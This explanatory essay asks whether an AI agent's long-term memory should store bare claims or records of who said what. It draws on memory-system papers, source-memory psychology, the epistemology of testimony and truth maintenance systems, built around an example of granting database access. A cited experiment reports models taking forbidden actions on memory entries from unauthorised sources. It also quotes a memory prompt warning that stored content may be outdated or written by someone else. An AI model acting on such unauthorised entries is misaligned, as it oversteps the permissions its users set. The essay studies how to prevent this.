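# Should an AI agent's long-term memory store beliefs or records of testimony?

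## The choice between storing a claim and storing who said it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next, such as looking up a file, sending a message or changing a setting. The model works from a prompt, the text it receives for a single call, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. Agents that serve the same people for weeks therefore have a long-term memory outside the model, often a database of short texts called entries. When somebody tells the agent something, the new entry can state the claim as a fact or record that this person made it. Designers disagree about which is better. The choice determines what the agent can find out later, when two people contradict each other or one of them takes a remark back.

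### How an external memory works

Published descriptions divide the process differently. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, count seven stages, while the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) has a loop of writing, managing and reading. Four steps are enough to follow what happens to a single remark:

1. **Write.** Software turns a stretch of conversation into one or more entries.
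2. **Store.** A database keeps the entries, with an index for finding them.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, a search picks out entries that seem relevant to it.
4. **Insert.** The program pastes those entries into the prompt.

The model can use an entry only after the last step. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a chapter for software developers, points out that saving a text does not make it visible to the model. According to *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), memory affects behaviour through the retrieved text, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. So if an entry leaves out who said something, the model that reads it weeks later has no other source for that information.

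A memory system chooses between storing a claim and storing who said it when it writes to memory. Some systems keep the conversation history as it is, or cut it into chunks by a fixed rule. Others use extraction, in which a language model rewrites the conversation into short standalone facts. For extraction, *MemCode* (2026) prompts the model for "dense, stand-alone facts" and has it skip greetings, replace pronouns with names, turn "yesterday" into a date and merge fragments into complete facts. None of these rules concerns how sure the speaker was.

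A detail left out of a memory record is easy to restore while the original conversation still exists, but often the conversation isn't kept for long. AWS's *Memory types* describes how AgentCore Memory, a commercial product, puts the raw conversation in a short-term store, from which a background process extracts long-term records that preserve "only the key insights". According to AWS's technical reference, *Memory*, the developer must set the raw events to expire after 1 to 365 days. With a setting of 30 days, a remark from 3 May is gone by early June, and only the extracted record remains.

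Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, put the loss in terms of information theory. Let X be the original conversation, Z = g(X) the compressed version that the memory keeps, and A the answer to some future question. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I(A; X) measures how much X reveals about A. No processing of Z can recover what g threw away. The inequality is mild taken alone, since it permits a compression that loses nothing of use. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose g before anyone has asked the question, a point that *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) also makes about extraction. Most everyday questions do not turn on who said a thing or how firmly, so a process tuned for brevity will tend to drop exactly that. In the words of *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a memory system is "a compressor with a database attached", and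 the words it has reason to discard include attributions, dates and hedges (words such as "probably" or "I think" that mark a claim as uncertain).

Extraction can also add things. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) compared 391 entries from two memory-writing systems with the conversations behind them. They found that 78 entries, a fifth, were either insufficiently supported or contradicted by the earlier conversation. A typical faulty entry combines true details into a stronger statement by adding a cause nobody mentioned or presenting a plan as something that has happened. Liu and Zhao could find these faults because they still had the conversations.

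### Dana's remark and four ways to store it

On 3 May Dana tells an agent, "I think Alice was promoted to admin." On 10 June Alice asks the same agent for access to the customer database, which only admins may have. What the agent finds in its memory depends on how it recorded Dana's sentence.

| Form of entry | What the memory holds |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Alice is an admin. |
| Claim with a source tag | Alice is an admin. (Source: Dana, 3 May) |
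| Report alone | On 3 May Dana said, "I think Alice was promoted to admin." |
| Report plus derived belief | Record 1: On 3 May Dana said, "I think Alice was promoted to admin." Belief 1: Alice is an admin. (Computed from record 1) |

A belief entry states a claim as true, with no speaker or doubt attached. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents memory systems turning hearsay into confident statements of this kind. A testimony record gives who asserted what, when and how firmly, without asserting the claim itself. If Dana said Alice got the promotion but Alice never did, the belief entry is false and the testimony record is still true.

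The source tag is a seemingly easy compromise that preserves some provenance, the record of where an entry came from. But it leaves out Dana's "I think," so anyone who reads the tag will assume she stated the promotion as fact.

In the fourth form, the memory keeps both the report and a conclusion drawn from it, with a link between the two. *Eywa* (2026) uses an unchangeable store of evidence and a layer of revisable facts that point back to it. In truth maintenance systems, an older family of reasoning programs, such links are called justifications. If Dana writes on 20 May that she had confused two people called Alice, the program can mark record 1 as withdrawn and use the link to find and recompute belief 1, which disappears unless another record supports it. If the memory held only the claim, the program would have no reliable way to match Dana's correction to an entry, or to determine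 whether that entry rested on her word alone or also on an email from the personnel office.

A good record also identifies who made a claim, whom it is about and who recorded it. In AI Engineer's example, a user named Mira tells an assistant that her colleague Leon prefers email. Mira is the speaker, Leon the subject and the assistant the recorder. A memory that merges these roles can store a preference that Leon never expressed, or attribute it to Mira. The confusion would be worse in the admin case, because Alice is the subject of the remark and also later benefits from it.

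### What makes an entry a belief

The wording of an entry does not settle whether it works as a belief. Clark and Chalmers (1998) write in *The extended mind* that "what makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays." In their thought experiment, Inga wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere and consults when he needs to. He wants to see the exhibition too, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was there even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address does for him what memory does for her.

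"The Extended Mind" lists four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he reads there, and he consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there. The paper regards the fourth feature as open to argument and leaves unanswered whether Otto believes a sentence that somebody else has slipped into the notebook.

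The third feature matters most for an agent's memory. An entry functions as a belief when the agent relies on it without a further check, whether or not software has beliefs in some richer sense. The fourth feature is often missing, since an extraction step can write "Alice is an admin" without anyone having judged whether Dana was right.

Clark and Chalmers also consider saying that Otto believes only that the museum is at the address in his notebook, and then reads the address. They reject this as "one step too many" because the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, so mentioning it adds nothing to an explanation of what he does. This is a good argument about Otto, but it applies poorly to an agent with many informants. The agent's entries come from Dana, web pages and tools, which are not equally likely to be right. The extra step is useful here because knowing that Dana made a claim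 helps the agent judge how likely it is to be right, while knowing only that the claim is in the notebook does not.

The same sentence can therefore be a belief in one system and a piece of evidence in another, depending on how the program reads it back. Mem0, a memory product for agents, instructs developers to pass the retrieved facts to the model, which then answers with "what it already knows" about the user. Under that arrangement "Alice is an admin" is a premise. LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, the text that another maker of agent software places around retrieved memory, has a warning that the contents may be "outdated, incorrect, or written by someone other than the current user". It tells the model to prefer the user's message and verified evidence wherever memory disagrees. There the identical sentence is a lead to follow up. (Taken literally, the instruction has an awkward result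 on 10 June. Alice is the current user, so if the memory held a doubt about her role, the model would have grounds for preferring her own word.)

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models were given a stored claim and a later task that depended on it. In half the cases the user had stated the claim. In the other half it came only from a source that gave the agent no permission to act on it, such as a third party's report. When the source was removed, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding permitted one in 49.4%, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the sentence reduced forbidden actions to 40.5%. A separate label for what the entry could authorise reduced them to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the sentence also named the source.

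In two cases out of five, the models acted on a claim whose wording showed that it came from a source with no authority. This counts against both the plain report and the source tag, which depend on the model taking the source into account. The result is limited because the labels in this test were correct by construction, and because they encode permission to act rather than truth. Alice's own statement that she is an admin might count as authorised and still be a lie.

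### What counts as testimony

Testimony usually means what one person tells another. For agents, a wider definition is more useful, covering any assertion the agent gets from a source, whether a person, a document, a tool's output, another agent or a note the agent wrote earlier. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same list of where memory entries come from. Whenever the agent uses one of these entries, it relies on the source having been right earlier.

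The wide definition covers both database queries and office gossip, but it allows sources to differ in reliability, the probability that a source's statement on a given matter is true. If the agent looked Alice up in the staff directory on 3 May and the directory listed her as an admin, that result is far better evidence than Dana's remark. It is still a report about 3 May, though, and Alice may have changed jobs by 10 June.

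The agent's own notes are the hardest to recognize as testimony. Suppose it wrote "Alice's admin status confirmed" on 12 May, after rereading what Dana had told it. The note reads like a finding, but its only evidence is Dana's "I think". Wang and colleagues separate influence from support because a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about agent memory often conflate three questions that can be answered independently. One is whether the memory stores claims, reports or both.

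The choice also affects when the agent forms a belief. If it stores the bare claim, it forms the belief on 3 May, before anyone needs it. If it stores only the report, it forms the belief on 10 June, when the model reads Alice's request and any newer reports that the search has found. It can form a derived belief at any time in between, perhaps in an overnight job, and can form it again whenever the records change.

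Either a rule or a language model can form the belief from the records. A rule might count someone as an admin only if the staff directory lists them or two managers have reported it. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same records, and a person can inspect it, but it needs records with fields it can compare and can't handle cases its author did not foresee. A language model can interpret hedges like "I think" and distinguish two people called Alice, but it is harder to predict. A system can also use both. In a second experiment by Zhan and colleagues, a model picked out the message that supported each entry, and a fixed rule then turned the sender's role into a permission label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while the number of permitted tasks completed went from 139 to 140.

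### The case for each side

Belief entries are short and ready to use. An agent can answer the question on 10 June from "Alice is an admin" with no further inference, and that one entry can stand for Dana's remark, an email and a directory listing. Petrov and colleagues, who work for the memory company xmemory, add that many practical questions are closer to calculation than to search. Listing every current admin, or finding which decisions nobody has revisited, requires settled values that a program can filter and count. In their toy example, a team tries the database Postgres, finds it too slow and switches to Redis. A store of raw text may later return Postgres, whereas a structured record lists Redis as active and Postgres as rejected. In the company's own evaluation, its system scored 97.1% on a memory benchmark, against 80.2% to 87.2% for competing products. That comparison favours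 structured records over text search, but it is weaker evidence for leaving out the speaker, because a structured record can have a field for one. Omri and colleagues also found that reducing history to small facts shortens the prompt at question time but takes orders of magnitude more model processing when the memory is built.

Testimony records let the agent check, reweigh or withdraw a report later, which belief entries do not. The agent can go back to Dana and ask how she knew. If she turns out to be careless about promotions, it can give less weight to every record that carries her name, including those from months ago. If she changes her mind, it can withdraw her report without disturbing what other people said. However, testimony records take more work to read. Ten reports about Alice take up more of the prompt than one conclusion, and listing the current admins means working through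 the reports about everybody. The model also has to draw the conclusion afresh at each request, so it may treat Dana's "I think" as good enough on 10 June but not on 11 June, even though no new information has come in.

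## People, who keep the belief and forget who told them

Most adults know that George Washington was the first president of the United States, but few can say who first told them. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) uses this example to illustrate how people remember much of what they learn from others but forget the source. In this respect, human memory stores belief entries, and it has worked well enough for a long time. Psychologists have measured what it loses, and philosophers have argued over whether someone who has forgotten the source is still entitled to the belief.

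### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a framework that much later research uses. Source monitoring means attributing a memory to an origin, such as a conversation, a newspaper or a dream. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that people infer the source from a memory's features, such as a voice, a place, a feeling or a trace of mental effort, because the memory typically has no label stating where it came from. Memories of real events tend to contain more visual detail than memories of imagined ones, so people usually take a vivid memory to be of something they saw.

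People mostly make this inference quickly and without noticing. When a mistake would be serious, they work more slowly and may look for further information. For example, someone who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party might recall that Frank was out of town that week. Correct and mistaken attributions come from the same process. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) gives examples of mistakes, from praising a restaurant to the friend who recommended it to remembering a dose of heart medicine that one only thought about taking.

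Content also serves as a clue. A reader may decide that a statement came from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics, an example in *Source memory for advertisements*. This works as long as sources behave as expected. If somebody asked a language model where the bare entry "Alice is an admin" came from, the model would have only plausibility to go on, and the personnel office is a more plausible source than Dana. (MEMIR, a memory design for agents, borrows from this research.)

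Schacter and colleagues measured how well people remember who told them a fact. Twenty-four students listened as two experimenters took turns reading invented facts, such as that Leonard Bernstein had never owned a television. The experimenters asked them to remember both the facts and who had read each one. Half the students took a test after 20 minutes and recalled 55% of the facts. The others came back after a week and recalled 31%. When students did recall a fact, they named the right experimenter 85% of the time after 20 minutes and 58% after a week. Guessing would have been right half the time, so after a week the students remembered little about who had read the facts.

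But the students rarely forgot that one of the experimenters had told them. They attributed a recalled fact to a guess or an outside source, such as television, in only 3% of cases after 20 minutes and 6% after a week. Patients with severe memory disorders made this error in 39% of cases, after delays of seconds or minutes. Schacter and colleagues call this error source amnesia, and they call confusing the two experimenters source forgetting. A bare belief entry doesn't record that anyone told the agent anything, so it resembles source amnesia, which healthy people seldom show within a week.

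The evidence establishes that people can remember a claim without its source, but it is less clear whether they forget sources faster than claims. *Dissociated Forgetting Patterns in Item Versus Source Memory* reports three experiments in which people studied pictures of objects at different places on a screen. Over about ten minutes, they forgot some of the objects but not the locations. Over 24 hours, they forgot more about the locations, once the analysis allowed for the objects already forgotten in the first minutes. Other experiments have found that both kinds of memory decline at the same rate.

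People can also forget a source almost immediately. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people saw a colour word and a patch of colour, one after the other, and judged whether they matched. They did this easily, but when they were unexpectedly asked which colour the patch had been, they were as likely to choose the word's colour as the patch's. They remembered both colours but not which one had been the patch, a detail that the matching task did not require. Extraction can lose the speaker just as early, when it writes the memory entry.

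### The sleeper effect

If listeners doubt a claim because of its source, forgetting the source should make the claim more convincing. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. Hovland and colleagues first reported it among American soldiers in the Second World War. An army propaganda film affected the soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after the showing than five days after.

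Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. In a typical experiment, people read a persuasive text along with a reason to discount it, such as a note that the author is untrustworthy or that the text is false. Researchers measure their agreement immediately and again an average of 18 days later. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, describe the sleeper effect as "notoriously difficult" to obtain or replicate. Small samples are one likely reason, since the median group given such a reason to discount the text had 27 people.

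The table shows the average change in people's agreement from the first measurement to the second, in standard deviations. A positive number means that agreement rose.

| What people received | Average change |
|---|---|
| Text from a credible source | −0.21 |
| Text with no information about its source | −0.11 |
| Text with a reason to discount it | +0.08 |
| No text at all | +0.08 |

On average, then, the opinions of people who had read a discredited text changed no more than those of people who had read nothing. There is firmer evidence that the gap in influence between credible and discredited texts narrowed, because the credible texts lost influence and the discredited ones did not. An agent that stored a rumour and a directory listing in the same words would close that gap completely as soon as it wrote the entries.

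A true sleeper effect appeared under some conditions. When the warning came after the text, and readers had the motivation and ability to think about what they read, agreement rose by 0.25, significantly more than among people who had read nothing. Agreement did not reliably rise when the warning came first. It rose by 0.22 when the warning was a note that the text was false, compared with 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy author. Part of that difference is due to timing, since every such note came after the text. Even so, there is only weak support for the popular version of the effect, in which people come to believe a known liar because they have forgotten who he was. There is better evidence that corrections wear off, which is more worrying for someone in Dana's position on 20 May.

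Forgetting the warning seems to play a part. In the 11 data sets with the relevant figures, agreement rose more where fewer people remembered the warning, although a comparison across studies cannot establish a cause. But in early experiments by Hovland and Weiss, participants could still name the untrustworthy source if asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the link between source and message had weakened, so people no longer thought of the source when they thought about the topic. A follow-up by Kelman and Hovland fits this explanation. Agreement fell by 0.21 when they reminded people of the source just before the second measurement and rose by 0.11 when they did not, though both figures are too imprecise to rule out no change. An agent could have the same problem if it kept its sources in a separate log and its search returned the claim without them.

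### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust

Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing a speaker. Reductionists, from David Hume to Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the position as requiring that those reasons not ultimately rest on more testimony and that the hearer have no standing reason to doubt the claim. Reductionists argue that dropping the requirement for positive reasons would permit gullibility, since a reader could then justifiably believe a random blogger just because nothing had yet counted against him.

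Reductionism supports storing testimony records. On this view, the agent should infer "Alice is an admin" from "Dana said that Alice is an admin" and "Dana is usually right about promotions". The first premise is a testimony record, and the second requires a history of what Dana said and whether it was true. An agent that stores only bare claims cannot build that history. But reductionism is a rule for accepting claims, so an agent could assess Dana's claim on 3 May, store only the conclusion and still comply with reductionism. It needs the record if it may have to reassess the claim later.

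Critics say reductionism is too demanding. If the hearer had to show that testimony in general is reliable, she would have to check a vast number of reports herself or rely on other people's word that they were true. If she had to assess only the speaker in front of her, small children could not learn from their parents, and a traveller could not accept directions from a stranger. An agent on its first day is in much the same position as the traveller. Its developer can tell it which sources to trust, but what the developer says is also testimony.

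Anti-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. In Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, someone sees aliens drop a notebook and finds a message in it, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the message but also no reason to believe it, and accepting it seems irrational. Agents that read web pages face the same difficulty daily, and Reid's argument from human honesty gives them little reason to believe pages that somebody wrote to deceive them.

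This default trust favours belief entries, since the hearer may accept a claim without inferring its truth from who said it. But the trust lasts only until a reason for doubt turns up, and such reasons are often about the speaker, such as that Dana mixed up two people or has never worked with Alice. Some anti-reductionists also require the hearer to stay alert for reasons to doubt. An agent that stores only the belief can't do this for reasons about Dana, because it can't tell which of its beliefs came from her. Even on the more trusting theory, the agent has a reason to keep the source after it accepts the claim.

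### Evidence that nobody remembers

Suppose the agent had better evidence than Dana's remark. On 3 May it reads Alice's promotion letter and stores "Alice is an admin", but by 10 June it no longer has the letter in memory. Philosophers call the human version of this the problem of forgotten evidence. If a belief is justified only while the believer still has reasons for it, much of what people remember is unjustified. If a belief can stay justified after those reasons are forgotten, two beliefs that seem identical to the believer can differ in whether they are justified.

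Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, sets out the difficulty with an ordinary case. The curtains are drawn, but he knows that the tree outside his window is a sycamore because he knew it this morning. Four plausible assumptions together make this impossible:

- Knowing something requires conclusive reasons for it.
- In cases of memory and testimony, those reasons are there only because somebody had them earlier.
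- The believer has to possess the reasons now.
- Neither memory nor testimony can carry reasons forward.

Preservationists give up the last assumption. Burge and Michael Dummett both compare testimony with memory, and hold that each can preserve a justification that somebody already had. On Burge's account, a person who once had good grounds for a belief can remain justified after forgetting those grounds. By the same reasoning, the agent's entry "Alice is an admin" would be well founded on 10 June because of the letter, even though the agent's memory has no record of the letter.

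A case from David Barnett, which Longworth discusses, shows how little this helps the agent. Sherlock, who is reliable and has good reasons, makes one claim, and Clouseau, who is unreliable and has none, makes another. The hearer has no evidence favouring either man. If Sherlock's unseen reasons justify her belief, she ought to believe him and doubt Clouseau, but that would be irrational because she knows of no difference between them. Barnett uses the case against transmissivism, the view that a belief can rest on reasons the believer does not possess. Longworth defends a stricter preservationism, on which accepting Sherlock's word can give the hearer his reasons, so she is no longer in the same position towards both men.

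Longworth's reply may work for people, but it doesn't seem to apply to a database. If two entries stored without their sources conflict, one from the promotion letter and one from gossip, the agent can't tell from the entries alone which to trust. An outsider who knew where they came from could call one justified and the other not. The agent needs to make that distinction itself, so it must have kept the letter or a record of it.

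Lackey challenges the comparison between testimony and memory with cases in which a hearer learns something the speaker does not know. Stella, a teacher with creationist convictions, tells her class what the textbook says about human evolution. She does not believe it and so does not know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. In another case, Persia's eye doctor warns her that his drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours, but they do not. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. Lackey argues that Fred, who never heard the warning, knows there was a badger, but Persia does not, because she had good reason to doubt her eyes.

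Defenders can reply that Stella only passes on knowledge held by the people who wrote the textbook. Persia's case is harder for them. Lackey makes a parallel argument about memory, in which a belief becomes knowledge when a misleading reason for doubt disappears. Thomas Senor replied that memory creates no knowledge here, since the original evidence supported the belief all along and the doubt only kept it from being knowledge. Defenders can say the same of what Persia saw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much recent work separates different versions of the transmission principle, some of which may escape these objections.

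Whoever is right about Fred, he heard the claim without the doctor's warning. He was lucky that the doctor was wrong. If the drops had worked as described, Fred would have been just as confident on much worse grounds. Similarly, when extraction removes Dana's "I think", an agent is as confident as if she had been sure. Lackey's third character, Quinn, believes whatever his friend Kevin says, however outrageous. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because he would have believed it despite any amount of evidence that Kevin was joking. A memory that stores every assertion as a fact is open to the same criticism, even about its true entries.

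### Harman's argument from clutter

Gilbert Harman thought that losing one's reasons was often sensible. In *Change in View* (1986) he argues that people can store, retrieve and think through only a limited amount, and should not clutter their minds with things they are unlikely to need. The reasons behind most beliefs belong in that category. A person may therefore accept a claim, forget the grounds and go on believing it, unless she comes to think that those grounds were bad. (Logicians know the wider dispute as one between foundations theories, which keep track of reasons, and coherence theories, which do not.)

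The storage part of this argument fails for an agent. Dana's sentence, with her name and the date, takes up perhaps 200 bytes, so a million such records would fit into 200 megabytes. But extra records do cause problems at retrieval, because they lengthen the prompt and can crowd useful entries out of the search results. If a search returns ten entries and ten people have mentioned Alice's promotion, it may miss the one report that she has since changed jobs.

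So Harman's argument still supports putting a short conclusion in the prompt, but it gives no reason to delete the records behind that conclusion, because an agent can leave something out of the prompt without forgetting it. Harman's exception is a reason to keep the records. A person who learns that Dana was mistaken might well remember which beliefs came from her, but a program that stores beliefs without their sources cannot.

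But stored records help only when the agent looks them up, and the sleeper effect suggests what can happen when a warning exists but doesn't come to mind. The agent needs a rule for when to look, and it could reasonably copy people, who Johnson and Mitchell note check sources more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. "Alice is an admin" may be enough for deciding whom to copy on an email, but the agent should read what Dana actually said before giving Alice access to the customer database.

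### What a log of utterances leaves out

Reductionists treat Dana's remark as evidence, much as a doctor treats a thermometer reading. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this leaves out the speaker's assurance. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her and vouches for its truth, and her assurance is part of what justifies your belief. An assurance counts only because the speaker intended it to, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that somebody was in a room even if he left the print by accident.

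Under Hinchman's definition of telling, Dana tells the agent that Alice is an admin if the agent recognizes that Dana intends it to gain a reason to believe this, to recognize her intention, and to gain the reason by recognizing that intention. Critics object that small children learn from their parents well before they can understand intentions about intentions. It is also debatable whether software can recognize such intentions in the required sense.

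Lackey raises a different objection, using the example of an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good a judge of what people say. Your friend assured only you, but Evelyn's belief seems no worse supported than yours. If that is right, an assurance does not make a claim more likely to be true, and an agent that only needs to estimate the probability that Alice is an admin can ignore the assurance.

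Even then, a log with only speaker, words and date omits context that the agent needs. "Dana said Alice is an admin" could describe her answer to a direct question, a joke, a line she read aloud from an old email, or a remark to a colleague in a channel that the agent monitors. She vouched for the claim if she was answering the question, but not if she was joking or quoting, and a joke or quotation is also weaker evidence. If she said "I think", that matters too, because it limits how far she vouched for the claim. For a directory lookup, the log needs only the query, the result and the time, because a tool doesn't vouch for anything.

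The remark to a colleague is the case closest to Evelyn's. It may be as good evidence of Alice's role as a direct answer would have been, but the agent is less likely to hear about it if Dana discovers she was wrong. She would have a reason to come back and correct the agent if she had told it about the promotion herself, but not if she didn't know it was listening. An agent that overheard her on 3 May should not take her silence since then as a sign that she still believes what she said.

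## Truth maintenance systems: storing the reasons for a belief

A truth maintenance system stores a program's reasons for its beliefs, so the program can find everything it concluded from a mistaken remark. Jon Doyle published the best-known early version in 1979. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) places it among the practical systems that came before AGM theory, a formal theory of how beliefs should change.

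### Doyle's system step by step

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes two programs, a problem solver that draws conclusions and a truth maintenance system that records them and works out which ones currently hold. The truth maintenance system treats every sentence as a symbol and does not interpret its content, so it cannot detect that two claims about Alice conflict unless the problem solver marks the conflict. In an agent, the language model would be the problem solver.

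Each sentence has a node, which is IN if the system currently believes the sentence and OUT if it does not. OUT does not mean false. For example, "Alice is an admin" is OUT before anyone has mentioned Alice.

A justification is a stored inference. It has a conclusion, an IN list of nodes that must be IN, and an OUT list of nodes that must be OUT. Two justifications cover the admin case:

| | IN list | OUT list | Conclusion |
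|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Dana said so; Dana is reliable on roles | Her role was revoked | Alice is an admin |
| J2 | Alice is an admin; Alice asked for access | (empty) | Alice should have access |

A justification is valid when every node on its IN list is IN and every node on its OUT list is OUT. A node is IN when at least one of its justifications is valid. On 10 June nobody has reported a revocation, so J1 is valid, "Alice is an admin" is IN, and so is "Alice should have access". The OUT list lets the system draw conclusions by default, so nobody has to prove that the company has not revoked Alice's role.

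On 12 June the staff directory reports that it has. The system then relabels its nodes:

1. The problem solver adds a justification for "her role was revoked", with the directory report on its IN list. The node goes IN.
2. J1 is no longer valid, because a node on its OUT list is now IN. The system looks for another valid justification for "Alice is an admin", finds none and marks the node OUT.
3. It follows the stored links forward from that node to J2, which has also lost its support. "Alice should have access" goes OUT.
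4. It stops when every label agrees with the justifications.

The other labels do not change. Dana did say that Alice was an admin, and she may have been right on 3 May, so an event in June is no reason to doubt her. If the directory turns out to have listed the wrong Alice, the program withdraws its support for the revocation. J1 becomes valid again and both conclusions return without the problem solver deriving them again.

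Relabelling a belief does not undo the agent's past actions. If the agent gave Alice access to the customer database on 10 June, she can still read it on 12 June, even though "Alice should have access" is now OUT. The agent needs a further rule requiring it to monitor the beliefs behind its past actions and, when one goes OUT, to revoke the access or ask a person.

Dana's correction of 20 May needs different treatment. "Dana said so" is still true after she takes the remark back, so that node should stay IN. The designer has to put "Dana took it back" on J1's OUT list as well, so that her correction makes J1 invalid. If an email from the personnel office provides another justification, "Alice is an admin" and the access decision both stay IN.

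Justifications must not be circular. Suppose the agent's note of 12 May, "Alice's admin status confirmed", counts as a reason to believe that Alice is an admin, and that belief was the agent's only reason for writing the note. After Dana's correction, the note and the belief would support only each other. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring every chain of support to end in something outside the chain. The check can involve the whole network of nodes, which is one reason de Kleer calls the older machinery cumbersome.

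### What happens when two beliefs conflict

The revocation was an easy case because it matched a node on J1's OUT list. New information often conflicts with a belief without showing where the mistake is. Suppose a supplier's invoice lists Alice as an outside contractor, and company rules bar contractors from being admins. In the memory, the invoice justifies "Alice is a contractor" as long as "the invoice is out of date" is OUT. The problem solver marks the combination of admin and contractor as a contradiction.

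Doyle's system now uses dependency-directed backtracking, tracing the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it. An assumption is a node whose current justification depends on another node being OUT. If the program takes Dana's reliability as given, there are two assumptions, "Alice is an admin" and "Alice is a contractor". The system picks one as the culprit and retracts it by giving a node on its OUT list a new justification, which makes that node IN. The new justification is built from the culprit's IN list and the remaining assumptions.

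If the system picks "Alice is an admin", it adds a justification for "her role was revoked" based on "Dana said so", "Dana is reliable on roles" and "Alice is a contractor". The memory is consistent again, but it contains a revocation that nobody reported. An agent that used this entry to explain why Alice lost her role might describe an event that never happened. A designer can avoid this by putting a neutral node, such as "J1 does not apply here", on the OUT list.

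The method saves a lot of searching. A simpler program undoes its most recent choice first, even if that choice had nothing to do with the conflict. De Kleer illustrates the waste with a puzzle that has three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations, and undoing the latest choice first takes 14, of which eight are easy to avoid. An agent that followed the simpler method could respond to the invoice by throwing out whatever it had learned most recently, perhaps that Mira is on holiday.

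### De Kleer's version, with a label for every belief

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. This makes it hard to work out what follows if Dana is wrong, because the program cannot compare its current beliefs with those it would have without relying on her. De Kleer adds that the system has no good way to change an assumption temporarily, because the only direct method is to introduce a contradiction, which it cannot then remove.

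He ran into this limit while writing programs that analysed electronic circuits. One of them, LOCAL, assumed that each component worked, predicted how the circuit would behave and compared the predictions with measurements. When a prediction and a measurement disagreed, at least one of the components the prediction depended on had to be faulty. The program therefore had to work with several incompatible sets of assumptions at once. An agent with many informants is in a similar position, with people and documents in place of components.

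De Kleer's assumption-based system attaches a label to every belief. The label lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows, and each such set is called an environment. To apply this to Alice, let each source's honesty and competence be an assumption:

- D: Dana is right.
- P: the personnel office is right.
- T: the training log is right.

Dana and the personnel office have both reported Alice's promotion. Dana has also reported that Alice finished a security course, and the training log records it too. Access requires both the promotion and the course.

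| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| Alice is an admin | {D}, {P} |
| Alice has finished the course | {D}, {T} |
| Alice should have access | {D}, {P, T} |

The system computes the last label from the other two by merging each environment in one with each environment in the other. This gives {D}, {D, T}, {D, P} and {P, T}. The system then drops {D, T} and {D, P} because {D} is enough on its own.

To find out what follows if Dana is wrong, the program leaves out D and checks which beliefs still have an environment among the remaining assumptions. This check compares sets and requires no relabelling. All three beliefs still have an environment, so Alice should have access even without Dana's word, provided that the personnel office and the training log are both right. If the training log were missing, the access decision would rest on Dana's word alone, and the agent would know to verify it before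 opening the database.

This is only what follows without relying on Dana. It leaves out anything that follows from her being wrong, because the basic system has no way to write "not D". If Dana had lied about the promotion to get Alice into the database, the lie would be a reason to refuse access, but the designer would have to add that inference separately.

The system also records contradictions as sets of assumptions. Let I be the assumption that the supplier's invoice is right. A contractor cannot be an admin, so the assumptions in {D, I} cannot all be true, and neither can those in {P, I}. De Kleer calls such sets nogoods. The system removes nogoods, and any larger set that contains one, from all labels. It can still reason in one context where Dana, the personnel office and the training log are right, and in another where the invoice and the training log are right. Alice has finished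 the course in both contexts, so the dispute about her role does not affect that belief.

On 20 May Dana admitted to one mix-up and gave no reason to doubt her other remarks, so a single assumption covering everything she says would be too crude. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that the program may later need to retract. Here the extra assumption is r, "this remark was not a mistake", and the first environment for "Alice is an admin" becomes {D, r}. When Dana corrects herself, the program declares {r} a nogood and keeps everything else that depends on D. Deleting the justification would be much slower, because the program would have to undo any nogoods it had derived from it.

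### The cost of keeping every context

With n assumptions there are 2^n sets, so ten assumptions give 1,024 sets and thirty give over a billion. An agent that attached one assumption to every remark would have thousands of assumptions, and a program that tried to list all their sets would never finish.

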